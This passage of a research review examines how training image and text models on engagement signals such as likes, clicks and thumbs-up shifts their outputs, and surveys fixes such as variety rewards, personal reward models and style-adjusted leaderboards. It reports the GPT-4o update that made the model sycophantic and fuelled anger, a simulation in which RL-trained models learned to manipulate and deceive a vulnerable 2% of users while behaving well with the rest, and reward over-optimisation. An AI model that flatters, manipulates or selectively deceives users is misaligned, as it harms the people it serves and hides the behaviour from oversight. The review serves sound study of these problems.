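This doesn't show that viewers like ugly or shocking pictures. A tweet can get likes because it announces a sale or a new phone, whatever the picture looks like, and EngageNet's drop from 0.62 to 0.45 shows how much the company and date help predict likes. Company pictures may also vary too little in attractiveness to affect likes much. In the test data, pictures in the high group averaged 5.10 on LAION's aesthetic scale and those in the low group 5.05. On this evidence, likes and ratings measure different things,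 but they don't necessarily favour opposite styles.

### Tuning an image model on likes

Khurana and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, in several ways, including fine-tuning on pictures from the high group and reinforcement learning with EngageNet's predicted likes as the reward. The table shows the results for captions from the high group.

| Version | Predicted engagement (0 to 100) | LAION aesthetic score |
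|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.1 | 5.20 |
| Fine-tuned on well-liked pictures | 62.0 | 4.81 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted likes | 58.3 | 5.18 |

Fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning, but it lowered the score from LAION's aesthetic predictor. That predictor was trained mostly on contest photographs, and a model that copies successful advertising apparently doesn't copy their look.

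The gains are only predictions from a version of EngageNet that had also trained on the test tweets. Nobody posted the pictures to count real likes. The team also ran a survey in which people chose the more appealing and engaging of two generated pictures, and their choices matched EngageNet's ranking 64% of the time. But those pictures came from three untuned generators of clearly different quality, so the survey didn't test the effect of tuning.

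Changing the prompt worked at least as well as changing the model. The team replaced captions from the low group with the most similar captions from well-liked pictures. In one case, a caption describing a living room with a couch and a coffee table was replaced with one describing a similar room with large windows. Predicted engagement rose by 12.4% on average, but that average includes a 37.7% rise for real pictures. For the generators alone, the average rise was about 10.5%.

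Tuning on stated choices also seems to raise predicted engagement. On captions from the low group, the image model SDXL scored 49.1, and a version that other researchers had tuned on human choices with DPO scored 51.4, a rise of 4.6%. On the same captions, reinforcement learning on predicted likes raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score by only 3.7%. The two models differ too much for a precise comparison, but the result is evidence against the idea that training on ratings and training on likes change pictures in opposite ways.

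Khurana and colleagues say little about colour and did not measure emotion. They had GPT-4 with vision compare more and less popular pictures from four brands, and its impressions linked vivid colour to popularity for only two. In its descriptions, Bulgari's more popular pictures had bright colours, and Lenovo's had vibrant colours and high-contrast backgrounds. Gucci's had a clear focus on the product and its texture, and Airbnb's had natural light and greenery.

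The tuned model's pictures looked more like advertisements, with better product shots and more appeals to the viewer's social life. When prompted for a joyful golden retriever by a Christmas tree, the tuned model made the Christmas theme more prominent. None of this resembles the anger on Twitter, but companies rarely post pictures of angry or grieving people. A model trained on their successful tweets will learn which cheerful pictures do best, but almost nothing about whether sad ones would have done better.

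### Pictures that other people reuse

An older study, *Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024), used a stronger kind of engagement than a like. It counted how often users of Picsart, a site for editing and sharing pictures, reused other people's AI-generated pictures in their own edits. The popular pictures were mainly the 1% reused most over ten months. Each unpopular picture came from the same prompt as a popular one and had received enough views for somebody to reuse it, but nobody had. The dataset covers 1.7 million pictures and about 1.5 million users.

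The reward model trained on these pairs picked the popular picture 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for PickScore, 60.5% for ImageReward and 59.4% for HPSv2. Guessing would give 50%. The last three are models of stated preference, and they predicted reuse on Picsart noticeably better than they predicted likes on company tweets. The design of the comparison may explain much of this difference. Both pictures in a Picsart pair came from the same prompt and appeared under the same public profile, so a sale announcement, for example, could not make one more popular than the other.

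Isajanyan and colleagues then used their reward model to tune Stable Diffusion 2.1. They scored a million generated pictures and fine-tuned the generator on the best and worst for each prompt, adding a special marker to the prompts of the worst ones. When generating new pictures, they used the marker to steer the model away from pictures like those. On general prompts, the tuned model beat the original 75.6% of the time on their reward model's score, 71.2% on LAION's aesthetic score and 71.4% on HPSv2. It did slightly worse on CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, winning 43.8% of comparisons.

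Training on this kind of engagement therefore made pictures more polished by the usual measures, much as training on ratings does. Some of the change may come from the instruction to avoid the marker, which alters the model's guidance as well as its training. Isajanyan and colleagues did not measure colour or emotional intensity. People who want material for their own edits may prefer useful pictures to emotionally moving ones. The prompts that set Picsart apart from other collections were for things like backgrounds, flowers and interior design.

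More recent products could offer better evidence if their developers described the training. Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, tunes its own versions of the open image model Qwen-Image. In *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), the company says it learned where general models fall short by watching millions of people make pictures, and that it evaluates its models with specially built scoring models. It doesn't say whether it trains the image models on likes, saves or any other user signal, so they can't count as evidence about engagement training.

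### Advertisements that people click

For text, the largest test with real users comes from Meta. Facebook advertisers can have a language model rewrite their text in several ways and choose which versions to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, AdLlama, on clicks. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes several earlier systems that learned from click rates.

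Meta's advertisers often test several texts with the same picture and audience, which gave Jiang and colleagues about seven million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their text. They labelled the advertisement with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs, and then used the model for reinforcement learning.

Clicks were a noisy measure of which advertisement was better. Each advertisement in the data had at least 2,000 views. If one text has a true click rate of 3.3% and another 3.1%, and each gets exactly 2,000 views, the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time. It is therefore not surprising that the reward model predicted the winner in new pairs only about 57% of the time.

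Noise of this kind shrinks the reward gap. In the example, one text is definitely better, but the data show only a 64% preference for it, a gap of about 0.6. With the same penalty on moving away from the starting model, a noisy signal therefore changes the model less than a clean one. Developers can make up for this by collecting more views for each text or lowering the penalty, so noise doesn't guarantee a mild result.

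Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Half got AdLlama and the rest got a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text. The click rates cover all of each advertiser's new advertisements of the relevant type, including any they wrote themselves, so the effect of AdLlama's own text could be larger.

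Jiang and colleagues reported almost nothing about how the writing changed. The model tended to write longer text during training, so they added a penalty for length. After too many training steps, the text became irrelevant or repetitive while its reward kept rising, a clear case of over-optimisation. They chose an earlier version to avoid this. They didn't report whether the advertisements became more urgent, cheerful or emotional, so the higher click rate could equally have come from clearer offers or from more emotional wording.

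Longer text also gets more votes on LMArena, so clicks and stated choices both seem to encourage length, though advertisements and chatbot answers are very different.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, a company that offers chatbots for entertainment, tried to make them more engaging. The researchers used people's interactions with the chatbots to train a reward model that scored replies. They left the chatbot itself unchanged, but had it write several possible replies and rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%.

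These gains are much larger than Meta's, though chat length and clicks aren't comparable. They also come from an old and rather weak model, GPT-J 6B, which left more room for improvement. More emotional replies could make conversations longer, but so could replies that make more sense or end with a question, and we can't tell from the gains alone which of these happened.

A chatbot that keeps people talking longer in one session doesn't always keep them coming back over months. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, who had the longest conversations tended to have fewer of them, while those who came back most often had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and Chai's changes increased both measures. But it means that "training on engagement" can refer to different goals. If intense conversations are also tiring, rewarding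 length would encourage them, while rewarding return visits might not.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In an account published in May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It considered these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But it also said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

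Thumbs-up data was only part of OpenAI's explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought the changes might have caused the problem together, even though each had looked good alone. It didn't publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs-up data. Before the release, a small test with users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

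The main fault was flattery. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people who compared two answers chose the flattering one only about half the time. ChatGPT's users may have rated flattery more favorably because it praised them and their own ideas, and because they had no less flattering answer to compare it with. That would be a difference between ratings and engagement signals, but because flattery can be calm, it would not show that training on engagement makes models more emotionally intense.

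OpenAI reported that the model, besides flattering users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A chatbot can do all this in an even tone. If a user writes that his sister has betrayed him, the reply "You're right, and you shouldn't forgive her" contains little emotion but may make him much angrier. Researchers who study engagement training would therefore need to measure users' emotions as well as the emotion in the text, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets.

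### Simulated users and audiences

In simulations, researchers can take training on feedback further than a company would allow. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback, such as thumbs-ups, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways to get good feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

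Training can teach a model to manipulate vulnerable users even if they are only 2% of all users, because the model can give different answers to different people. Say a manipulative answer gains one point of reward with a vulnerable user and loses one with anyone else. A model that couldn't tell them apart would lose 0.96 points on average by manipulating everyone, so it would learn not to. But if the model can recognise vulnerable users, it gains a point each time it manipulates one of them and loses nothing with the others, because it doesn't manipulate them.

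The same could happen with emotional intensity. If a few lonely or angry users reward heated conversation, a chatbot could learn to be intense with them and calm with everyone else. An average over all users might show almost no change. However, Williams and Carroll used simulated users, who are more predictable than real ones, and studied deception and manipulation rather than emotional intensity.

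El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

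With this second method, the trained models beat their original versions between 50.5% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the model and task. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for several problems. The table's first two columns of figures show the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method. The last two show the average change across both models and both methods, first for the audience with biographies, then for one with only details such as age and income.

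| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Average change, biographies | Average change, demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
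| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

The percentage changes make some of these effects look larger than they are. Llama's false sales claims rose by 14%, for example, which is only about three more per thousand pitches. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts but fell in Llama's. With the second audience, two of the five problems did not increase on average. Only populism and false sales claims rose for both models with both training methods and both audiences.

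Populism is the closest of the five to emotional intensity. In El and Zou's example, the original model's message describes a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models' messages refer to "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The language also gets stronger in one of the news examples, where a "deadly explosion" becomes a "devastating blast" after one kind of training and a "brutal bombing" after the other. These are single examples, and El and Zou didn't measure emotional intensity across all the messages. A populist statement can be fairly mild, and a false one can have no emotional content, like the invented claim in their sales example that a watch case is made of silicone.

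The study is also less about engagement than its subject suggests. The simulated people read two messages side by side, explained their reactions and picked one, which is much closer to what a rater does than to scrolling past a post or lingering on it. If the heated wording turns out to be a general effect, it would support the idea that comparisons favour intensity as much as the idea that clicks do.

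### Comparing engagement with ratings

Flattery, falsehood and emotional intensity can all increase engagement, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. The table lists them separately and distinguishes real audiences from simulated ones.

| System | Source of the signal | Reported change in content | Was emotional intensity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ranking | Real users | More anger, anxiety and sadness | Yes, for four emotions |
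| Stable Diffusion tuned on company tweets | Real likes, but only predicted gains | Pictures more like advertisements | No |
| Stable Diffusion tuned on Picsart reuse | Real users' edits | Higher scores for looks | No |
| AdLlama | Real clicks, tested on real users | Longer text before the penalty | No |
| GPT-4o update | Real users, among other signals | More flattery and agreement | No published measurement |
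| Chatbots with simulated users | Simulated feedback | Manipulation and deception | No |
| Models competing for an audience | Simulated choices | More populism and, in some cases, falsehood | No |

Only one of the systems has a direct measurement of emotion, and that system doesn't generate anything. Its results support the claim that engagement favours stronger emotion than people say they want. The two image studies show no sign of this, but neither tested for it, and their pictures came from settings where strong negative emotion is rare.

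None of the studies trained the same generator once on engagement and once on ratings. Meta's data would suit this comparison well. Researchers could show raters the same pairs of advertisements, ask which text is better, and train one copy of a model on their answers and another on the clicks. Both copies would need to end up equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, the noisier signal might seem to have a milder effect only because it had changed the model less. Readers could then rate how strong and how positive the emotion was in each copy's texts, and how the texts made them feel.

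## Design choices that might counter the drift

A developer who finds a model too glossy or loud can change whose judgements it learns from, what training rewards, what users can adjust, or how the company compares versions. Most measures below aim at salience, polish or variety, and for several, the only evidence that they helped is the developer's claim.

### One group's taste

In July 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux, released the model that appeared as Flux Krea in Guo and colleagues' tests. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* (2025) reported that the companies promised no "AI look" and no blown-out highlights. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea's team thought that public preference data often introduced symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions. The team fine-tuned the model, then ran preference optimisation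 on judgements collected in house, and found that carefully chosen sets of under a million pictures worked better than large mixed ones.

Krea reasoned that pooling many people's judgements helps with things that have a right answer, such as anatomy or spelling, but is harmful for matters of taste. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how pooling could produce a look that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half the raters love fashion photography, the other half love minimalist drawings, and everybody finds a glossy illustration acceptable. The fashion lovers choose a fashion photograph over a glossy illustration 73% of the time, but the drawing lovers strongly dislike fashion photography and choose the illustration 95% of the time. Overall, the illustration wins 61% of comparisons. It beats minimalist drawings by the same margin, with the groups' roles reversed. If the starting model makes all three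 kinds equally often, 98% of its pictures will be glossy illustrations after complete tuning at β = 0.1.

Tuning on the fashion lovers alone would avoid the compromise, but it would give the drawing lovers something they like even less. An opinionated model therefore replaces the bias of a crowd with that of a few people whom the users didn't choose. This matters less if users can pick among several such models than if a company offers a single default.

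Ordinary raters don't seem to have minded the plainer look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro], though it gives no figures. In Guo and colleagues' face test, Flux Krea's faces also showed sadness and anger at least as recognisably as Flux Dev's. Neither result shows the effect of the choice of raters alone, because Krea also changed the fine-tuning pictures and the training method.

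### Limiting drift from the original model

For Krea 2, its 2026 model, the company again relied on a small circle of judges. Preference optimisation began with a large set of synthetic pairs and ended with a calibration stage that used only human judgements. Krea collected all of these judgements in house, from people who knew the model's strengths and quirks. They might notice that the model keeps producing blazing sunsets, which a stranger who liked one of them would not know, but they may also share blind spots.

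Krea also changed DPO itself. The DPO loss depends only on how the winning picture's probability has changed relative to the losing picture's. If training makes the winner 2.7 times as likely as before and the loser 2.7 times less likely, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 7.4. The loss would be the same if the winner became 20 times less likely and the loser 148 times less likely. Krea saw this second pattern, in which both pictures become less likely at different rates, with several mixtures of preference data.

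Lowering the probability of both pictures would do no harm if both were worse than what the model already made, but often at least one wasn't. The lost probability can go to pictures that nobody has compared. In Krea's runs, the model drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining and produced fine-grained artefacts late in training. The company's variant of DPO, STPO, adds a second loss term and alters the original formula to reduce the drift.

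Krea gives no figures for the improvement. Like a larger β, staying close to the original model should also limit the amplification of small preferences but leave more flaws uncorrected.

### Separate rewards and checklists

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, Krea uses separate rewards for general aesthetics, prompt adherence, correct lettering, and the absence of structural faults. The last reward addresses a problem that Hong and colleagues found in HPSv2, which barely distinguished clean pictures from faulty ones. Krea trained a dedicated model to detect extra fingers and malformed limbs because general-purpose AI judges often missed them.

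To score prompt-following, Krea breaks each prompt into requirements that a judge can check one by one. For "a man weeping on a bench in flat grey light", the checklist might be a man, a bench, weeping and flat grey light. A picture with a sunset fails one of the four items and loses 0.25 points. If the sunset also raises the aesthetic score by 0.3, the total reward rises by 0.05 when the two rewards count equally, but falls by 0.2 when the checklist counts double. Krea doesn't publish how it weights the two rewards.

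A checklist drawn from the prompt can keep a model from giving a weeping man a wistful smile instead, but it has little effect on details the prompt leaves out. If the user types only "a man on a bench", the checklist has no item for the light or the man's mood, so the aesthetic reward determines both.

Krea also gives less weight to prompts whose pictures all score about the same, or removes them, because they teach the model little. This may also reduce GRPO's tendency to exaggerate trivial differences between nearly identical pictures, a problem Wang and colleagues pointed out, since it would occur on those prompts.

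### Rewards for variety

A reward model scores one picture at a time, so it can't penalise a generator for making the same picture again and again. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe what follows. Let $w_k$ be the share of pictures of kind $k$, and $\bar r_k$ their average reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar r_k - \bar r\right)$$

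where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the pictures. Any kind that scores above average grows at the expense of the rest. Solving the equation gives

$$w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\, e^{\bar r_k t}$$

which is the earlier formula for an ideally tuned model with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. Training for twice as long without a penalty therefore does the same as halving β, and the favoured kind keeps growing for as long as training continues.

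Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give unusual pictures a larger bonus. They generate a group of pictures from one prompt, sort them into clusters by how similar they look, and give each picture a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the size of the group and $n$ is the size of the picture's cluster. If 12 of 16 pictures are sunsets and 4 are grey skies, each sunset gets a bonus of about 1.15 and each grey sky gets 2.

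The bonus stops the runaway growth. If dramatic pictures earn 0.2 more reward than calm ones and the bonus has a weight of 0.2, their share settles at about 78%. With a weight of 1, it settles at about 57%. (This assumes that the clusters separate dramatic pictures from calm ones, and it leaves out the other parts of training.)

A variety bonus could make a calm model more dramatic, because it pushes the model towards producing each kind of picture equally often, however common each kind was to begin with. If 2% of waterfall pictures have a rainbow and raters don't care either way, rewarding the rare rainbow pictures makes rainbows more common.

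Liu and colleagues also changed when the model has to stay close to its starting point. They found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety, because those steps settle the overall composition. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting point is weakest in those steps, because it is divided by the amount of noise. They replaced it with one that is strong early and relaxes later. Together, the two changes gave 13% to 18% more variety at matched quality, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux as the generators and PickScore and HPSv3 as the rewards. The pictures could still all be glossy, since more variety only requires them to differ from one another.

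Other methods set a target for variety. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, the developer names the kinds of picture wanted, such as seven colour schemes, and rewards a group of pictures for its best attempt at each. One good grey picture therefore earns the group the reward for grey. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) aims to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. If a dramatic version of a scene earned 55 points and a calm version 45, the model would make the dramatic one 55% of the time, rather than exaggerating the difference in reward exponentially. The method came close to its target shares in a simple navigation task, and it made both prompts and pictures more varied when the researchers used it to train a prompt rewriter.

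Krea needed a variety reward for its prompt rewriter too, so it rewarded rewrites that led to visibly different pictures to keep the rewriter from settling on one safe style. When Krea tried lowering the reward's weight during training, the pictures quickly became less varied once the weight was too small, so it kept the reward on throughout. Krea ran and reported this experiment itself, and the finding is about the rewriter, not the image model. Krea also gave the rewriter extra examples of visually rich, artistic pictures, which might itself encourage drama.

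At an AI Engineer conference, a speaker from Krea illustrated the loss of variety with the prompt "burning skull". The slide showed four varied pictures from Krea 2 above four similar orange skulls from a model labelled ChatGPT 2 (AI Engineer, 2026). One prompt chosen by a competitor proves little, but each orange skull was acceptable on its own, so anyone judging them one at a time would have missed the lack of variety.

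### Correcting the reward

A developer can also try to remove the reward's bias toward glossy images. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) noticed that HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture made for a minimalist prompt. The score fell when they added "realistic" to the prompt before scoring.

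D²-Align learns a correction to HPSv2.1's numerical representation of a prompt, rather than searching for the right words. With the generator held fixed, the method first finds the shift in this representation that most raises the scores of the generator's pictures. It then freezes the shift and tunes the generator on the corrected score. This may work because the starting pictures already score well after the correction, so the generator gains less by abandoning their style.

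The test used 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, styles, layouts and tones. The table shows Flux Dev's results on two of these, where higher numbers mean more variety.

| Version | Variety of tone | Variety of style | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.408 | 0.179 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.130 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.367 |
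| Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.316 | 0.133 | 0.343 |
| D²-Align on HPSv2.1 | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.343 |

Training with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 alone cut tonal variety by 59%. In the sample pictures, both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO defaulted to one look when the prompt asked for black and white or low-key lighting. This is some of the better evidence that preference training can override an explicit request about salience.

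D²-Align and Flow-GRPO with CLIP ended with the same HPSv2.1 score, 0.343, but D²-Align kept much more variety. This suggests that changing the model less doesn't fully explain D²-Align's variety, although its score was lower than those of the two versions that lost the most variety. Adding CLIP to the reward is the easier fix, and it recovered more than half of the variety of tone that Flow-GRPO had lost. The comparison covers only one generator, and D²-Align and the test come from the same team.

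### A reward for each person

If averaging people's preferences causes the drift, a developer could instead predict what each user likes. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures from Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Fifteen people rated each picture on its own, using a slider from "bad" to "excellent". The researchers trained a model, PAM∃LA, to predict a person's rating from the picture, the prompt, and personal details such as age and nationality. For a new user, the model uses their ratings of 15 pictures and draws on the five known users with the most similar taste.

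PAM∃LA correctly predicted which of two pictures a new user preferred 66.3% of the time, only slightly more often than HPSv3 (64.3%). On pairs where users disagreed, which are the ones that call for a personal model, its accuracy was 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new users, compared with 50% for guessing.

Using these scores to choose prompts gave a more striking result. A language model wrote 20 versions of a prompt, Flux 2 generated an image from each, and the best-scoring prompt became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. People then compared the final images in pairs without knowing how they were made. The last column converts the published Elo scores into win rates.

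| Picture | Elo score | Expected wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Chosen for another user's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Original prompt | 1016 | – |
| Chosen by HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Chosen by Q-Align, another general scoring model | 922 | 37% |

People judged the pictures to be worse when the general scores were raised, and Maerten and colleagues describe those pictures as oversaturated. The generator never changed, so this over-optimisation came from the prompt alone. Nearly half of PAM∃LA's gain remained when the pictures were tailored to someone other than the person judging them, so better data may have mattered almost as much as personal taste. The pictures were tailored to only six people, all from the training data, and the published example prompts are mostly about houseplants. The results may not carry over to faces or sad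 scenes.

Tailoring images to each user's taste doesn't necessarily make them calmer. Maerten and colleagues say that PAM∃LA favours realism over the AI look, but for one user it turned a plain prompt about concrete walls and fig trees into a "cinematic, high-contrast photograph" with a mystical, foggy forest. It added vibrant colours to another user's prompts and golden light to a third's. Pictures steered towards younger users were more saturated. Maerten and colleagues suggest that general reward models have learned the taste of whichever group did most of the rating. HPSv3's annotators were mostly under 40, but the saturation in this test reflects PAM∃LA's predictions about young people, not choices they made.

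*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents a model that puts a user's taste into words. The model explains each of the person's past choices, derives criteria from the explanations, and scores new pictures against them. A user could in principle read and correct these criteria, which nobody can do when taste is represented as a list of numbers. In a test, 75 people ranked sets of four pictures made from deliberately vague prompts. Two general scores, PickScore and HPSv2, agreed with these people's choices 52% and 43% of the time, so they were of little use once the pictures differed mainly in style.

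Personal rewards require users to rate pictures first and the company to store a profile of each person. They could also narrow what a person sees. For example, someone who happens to like three pictures of stormy skies on the first day may keep getting stormy skies for a long time.

### Raw modes and sliders

Before Midjourney began selling personalisation, its algorithms filled the gaps in a prompt with the combined preferences and biases of its community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Users can now build a profile by rating pictures. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200. Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page for version 6, says that users can also adopt another person's taste by using a code for that person's profile.

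Midjourney also lets users turn down its house style. According to Midjourney's *Raw*, the standard mode automatically adds the company's own creative touch, while Raw mode switches this off and often makes images from simple prompts look more like photographs. During the trial of version 8, Midjourney recommended Raw to anyone who wanted a plainer look. The default has since moved further from that look. In *Version 8.2*, from July 2026, the company said pictures should be more "bold" and "edgy", and thanked users for the ratings that had made the update possible.

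A switch like this takes the developer little effort and leaves the popular default in place for everyone else. It helps only people who know about it, and Midjourney publishes no measurements of how it affects colour, finish or mood. Krea goes further by releasing Krea 2 Raw, which has had no preference training. On its code page, Krea tells users to train small add-ons on the raw model and then run them on the fast, finished one, so that they can add their own taste without starting from Krea's. Training an add-on takes more skill than typing a word at the end of a prompt.

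*AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers finer control through sliders that set brightness, detail, realism and safety to any value from 0 to 1. It defines brightness as the average lightness of the pixels and detail as how widely the grey levels vary, and it measures realism by using CLIP to compare the picture with descriptions of a photograph and of a cartoon. A small network turns each setting into extra input alongside the prompt, and Flux itself stays unchanged.

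Ten people compared sequences of pictures made at rising settings and chose AttriCtrl's as the most natural progression 86% of the time. Its accuracy was less impressive. The table shows the average gap between the requested and actual values.

| Attribute | Number written in the prompt | AttriCtrl |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.279 | 0.206 |
| Detail | 0.414 | 0.360 |
| Realism | 0.271 | 0.251 |

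If the requested values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a system that ignored the slider and always produced 0.5 would miss by 0.25 on average. Only the brightness slider has a smaller average error. The sliders may still move pictures in the right direction, as the ten viewers thought, but a user who wants a little less detail will have to experiment. None of the four sliders controls emotion, although the brightness slider could make a sunset less glaring.

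### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Developers who compete for votes have an incentive to make their models flashy. Leaderboard operators can weaken it by estimating how much of each model's success comes from style, using a regression like the one in Chen, Chiang and colleagues' study of LMArena.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A usually writes longer answers with more formatting, but sometimes B's answer is longer. By comparing votes across many such pairs, the regression can estimate how much length and formatting affect the vote. If they account for 0.3 of the gap, only 0.11 is left, and A would win about 53% of votes if both models' answers had the same length and formatting. The leaderboard can rank the models by that figure.

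This works only if the models' styles overlap. If one model always wrote long answers and every other model always wrote short ones, nobody could tell from the votes whether people liked the length of its answers or their content. The adjustment can also be unfair, because the extra length may make an answer better. And it covers only the features somebody has thought to measure, so a correction for length and emojis would not adjust for any votes an answer won with an overwrought metaphor.

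An image leaderboard could correct for saturation, contrast and the attractiveness of faces in the same way. Mannering and colleagues' simulation suggests that faces alone could be worth more than 100 Elo points, so the correction might change the rankings considerably.

Adjusting the rankings for style doesn't change the models themselves, and a developer who trains on the raw votes will still reward length. Developers could use the same estimates in training by subtracting the style terms from the reward, but the model can then exploit anything those terms fail to capture. Adjusted rankings have moved some models up and others down, but it is unknown whether developers responded by making plainer models.

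### The measures compared

The table also covers the measures from earlier sections. "Strong" means that researchers measured the intended change in the outputs of several models. None of the evidence includes ratings of emotional intensity before and after the change.

| Measure | Main target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the part of guidance that raises contrast | Salience | Strong: saturation fell with little or no loss of quality |
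| Correcting the reward's direction (D²-Align) | Salience and variety | Moderate: tone and style stayed varied, in one generator |
| Combining reward models | Salience | Weak to moderate: more balanced colours in sample pictures, and CLIP restored some variety |
| A plainer default or a Raw mode | Salience and polish | Weak: companies describe the effect but don't measure it |
| Sliders for brightness and detail | Salience | Weak to moderate: ten viewers approved, but accuracy was poor |
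| Training on a small group's taste | Salience and polish | Weak: the developer's own tests, with several changes at once |
| Asking raters about fidelity instead of beauty | Polish | Weak: a smaller bias among 47 people |
| Correcting scores for attractive faces | Polish | Moderate for the scores; no test on a tuned generator |
| Adding counter-examples to preference data | Jargon and vagueness in text | Moderate: fewer conflicts with people, but overcorrection elsewhere |
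| Penalising agreement with false beliefs | Sycophancy | A proof, with no trained model |
| Limiting drift in DPO (STPO) | Artefacts, and perhaps amplification in general | Weak: the developer's report, without figures |
| Prompt-specific checklists | Any property the user asks for | Weak: no published test of the checklist alone |
| Variety bonuses | Variety; may raise or lower drama | Moderate: more variety at matched quality |
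| Personal reward models | Whatever each user likes | Moderate: viewers preferred the results, but only six users had tailored pictures |
| Adjusting leaderboards for style | Length, formatting and tone | Moderate for rankings; no evidence of a change in models |
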